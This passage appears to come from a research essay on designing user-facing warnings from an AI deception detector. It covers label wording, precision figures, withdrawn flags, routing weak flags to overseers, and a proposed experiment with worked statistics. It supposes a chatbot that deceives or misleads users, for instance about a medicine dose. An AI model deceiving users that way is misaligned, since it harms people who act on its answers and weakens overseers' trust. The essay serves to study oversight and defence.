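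The label "may be deceptive" will probably do the most harm when it is wrong, because it suggests a motive. Calling the problem "inaccuracy" would be milder but could also mislead people, since about 76% of flagged answers in the earlier example of a deception detector were accurate. A label could mention both the possible dishonesty and the accuracy rate: "The AI may not have been honest here, but about three in four answers with this warning are factually correct." Users might find this confusing, and nobody appears to have tested anything like it.

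### Stating precision and withdrawing flags

A label that gives the detector's precision, such as "about half of these warnings are correct", would help users who assume that nearly all of them are. The company should not give overall accuracy instead, because a detector with that precision still classifies 95% of all answers correctly, since most answers are accurate and get no warning.

People can use precision figures in some settings. The students in the chemical plant experiment knew how often each kind of alert was right and adjusted their responses to match, but they had also practiced on 100 containers and heard a sound after every mistake. People in the Loconte experiment also knew how accurate their lie detector was, but they gave too little weight to accusations from the more accurate one. No one has tested a precision figure shown beside a deception flag.

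A company could also withdraw a flag when a reviewer finds it was wrong. A notice that reads "We checked this answer and the dose is correct" should make the woman more confident in the dose than she was before the flag, because a person has confirmed it. But frequent withdrawals would show her how often the flags are wrong, and she might start ignoring them. Explaining the cause of each mistake, as Mackie advises for public hazard warnings, might prevent this. Withdrawals are untested for AI answers, and they can't help someone who has already acted on the flag or never sees the notice.

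### Sending weak signals only to overseers

The company could show users only strong flags and send the weak ones to overseers. In the threshold example, this would spare users 325 false alarms in every 10,000 answers. Overseers would review 387 answers, which would take about 32 hours at five minutes each.

Users would also see no warning on 62 bad answers. A weakly flagged answer has a 16% chance of being bad, and if it gives a dose, the woman with the headache would want to know about that risk. An overseer who finds the error the next day may be too late. The woman also has an interest in knowing that a chatbot may be trying to mislead her, even if nobody is sure yet. The company has its own reason to withhold such warnings, because they make its product look bad.

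Overseers should see weak flags before users do only if they can act before the user does, or if a mistake would do little harm. Weak flags on answers about medicines should also go to users, with clear advice on how to check the answer. If the company withholds weak flags on other subjects, it should tell users, so that they don't read too much into a missing flag. No experiment appears to have measured how this arrangement affects users' trust.

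### How to test the designs

A good test would follow people long enough to see whether they start to ignore flags. Suppose each participant sees 20 AI answers a day for ten days, at a base rate of 5%. With a detector like the one above, the 200 answers would divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 8 | 2 |
| Accurate | 8 | 182 |

A control group would see the same 200 answers with no flags. Other groups could see "may be inaccurate", "may be deceptive", graded flags that state their precision, or sources without flags. The researchers should choose at random which accurate answers get a false alarm, because real detectors may wrongly flag answers that people would have doubted anyway. Half of each group should learn every day which flags were wrong. If discovering false alarms makes people ignore true flags, this should happen mainly in that half.

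For each question, participants would give their own answer, see the AI's, rate from 0 to 100 how likely the AI is to be right, and then give a final answer. The researchers would use the ratings to measure how well participants distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They would compare the ratings with the control group's, separately for flagged and unflagged answers, to find the warnings' effect on each. To measure under-reliance, they would count how often participants who started with a wrong answer rejected a correct one from the AI. They should also record how often participants check an answer.

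The study would have to be large, with about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, if people's average belief in wrongly flagged answers has a standard deviation of 20 points.

By Bayes' rule, if control participants think the answers are about 95% likely to be accurate, a group that weighs its flags correctly should average about 97% on the 190 accurate ones. If a group averages less than 95%, the flags are lowering its trust in accurate answers more than the detector's errors can justify.
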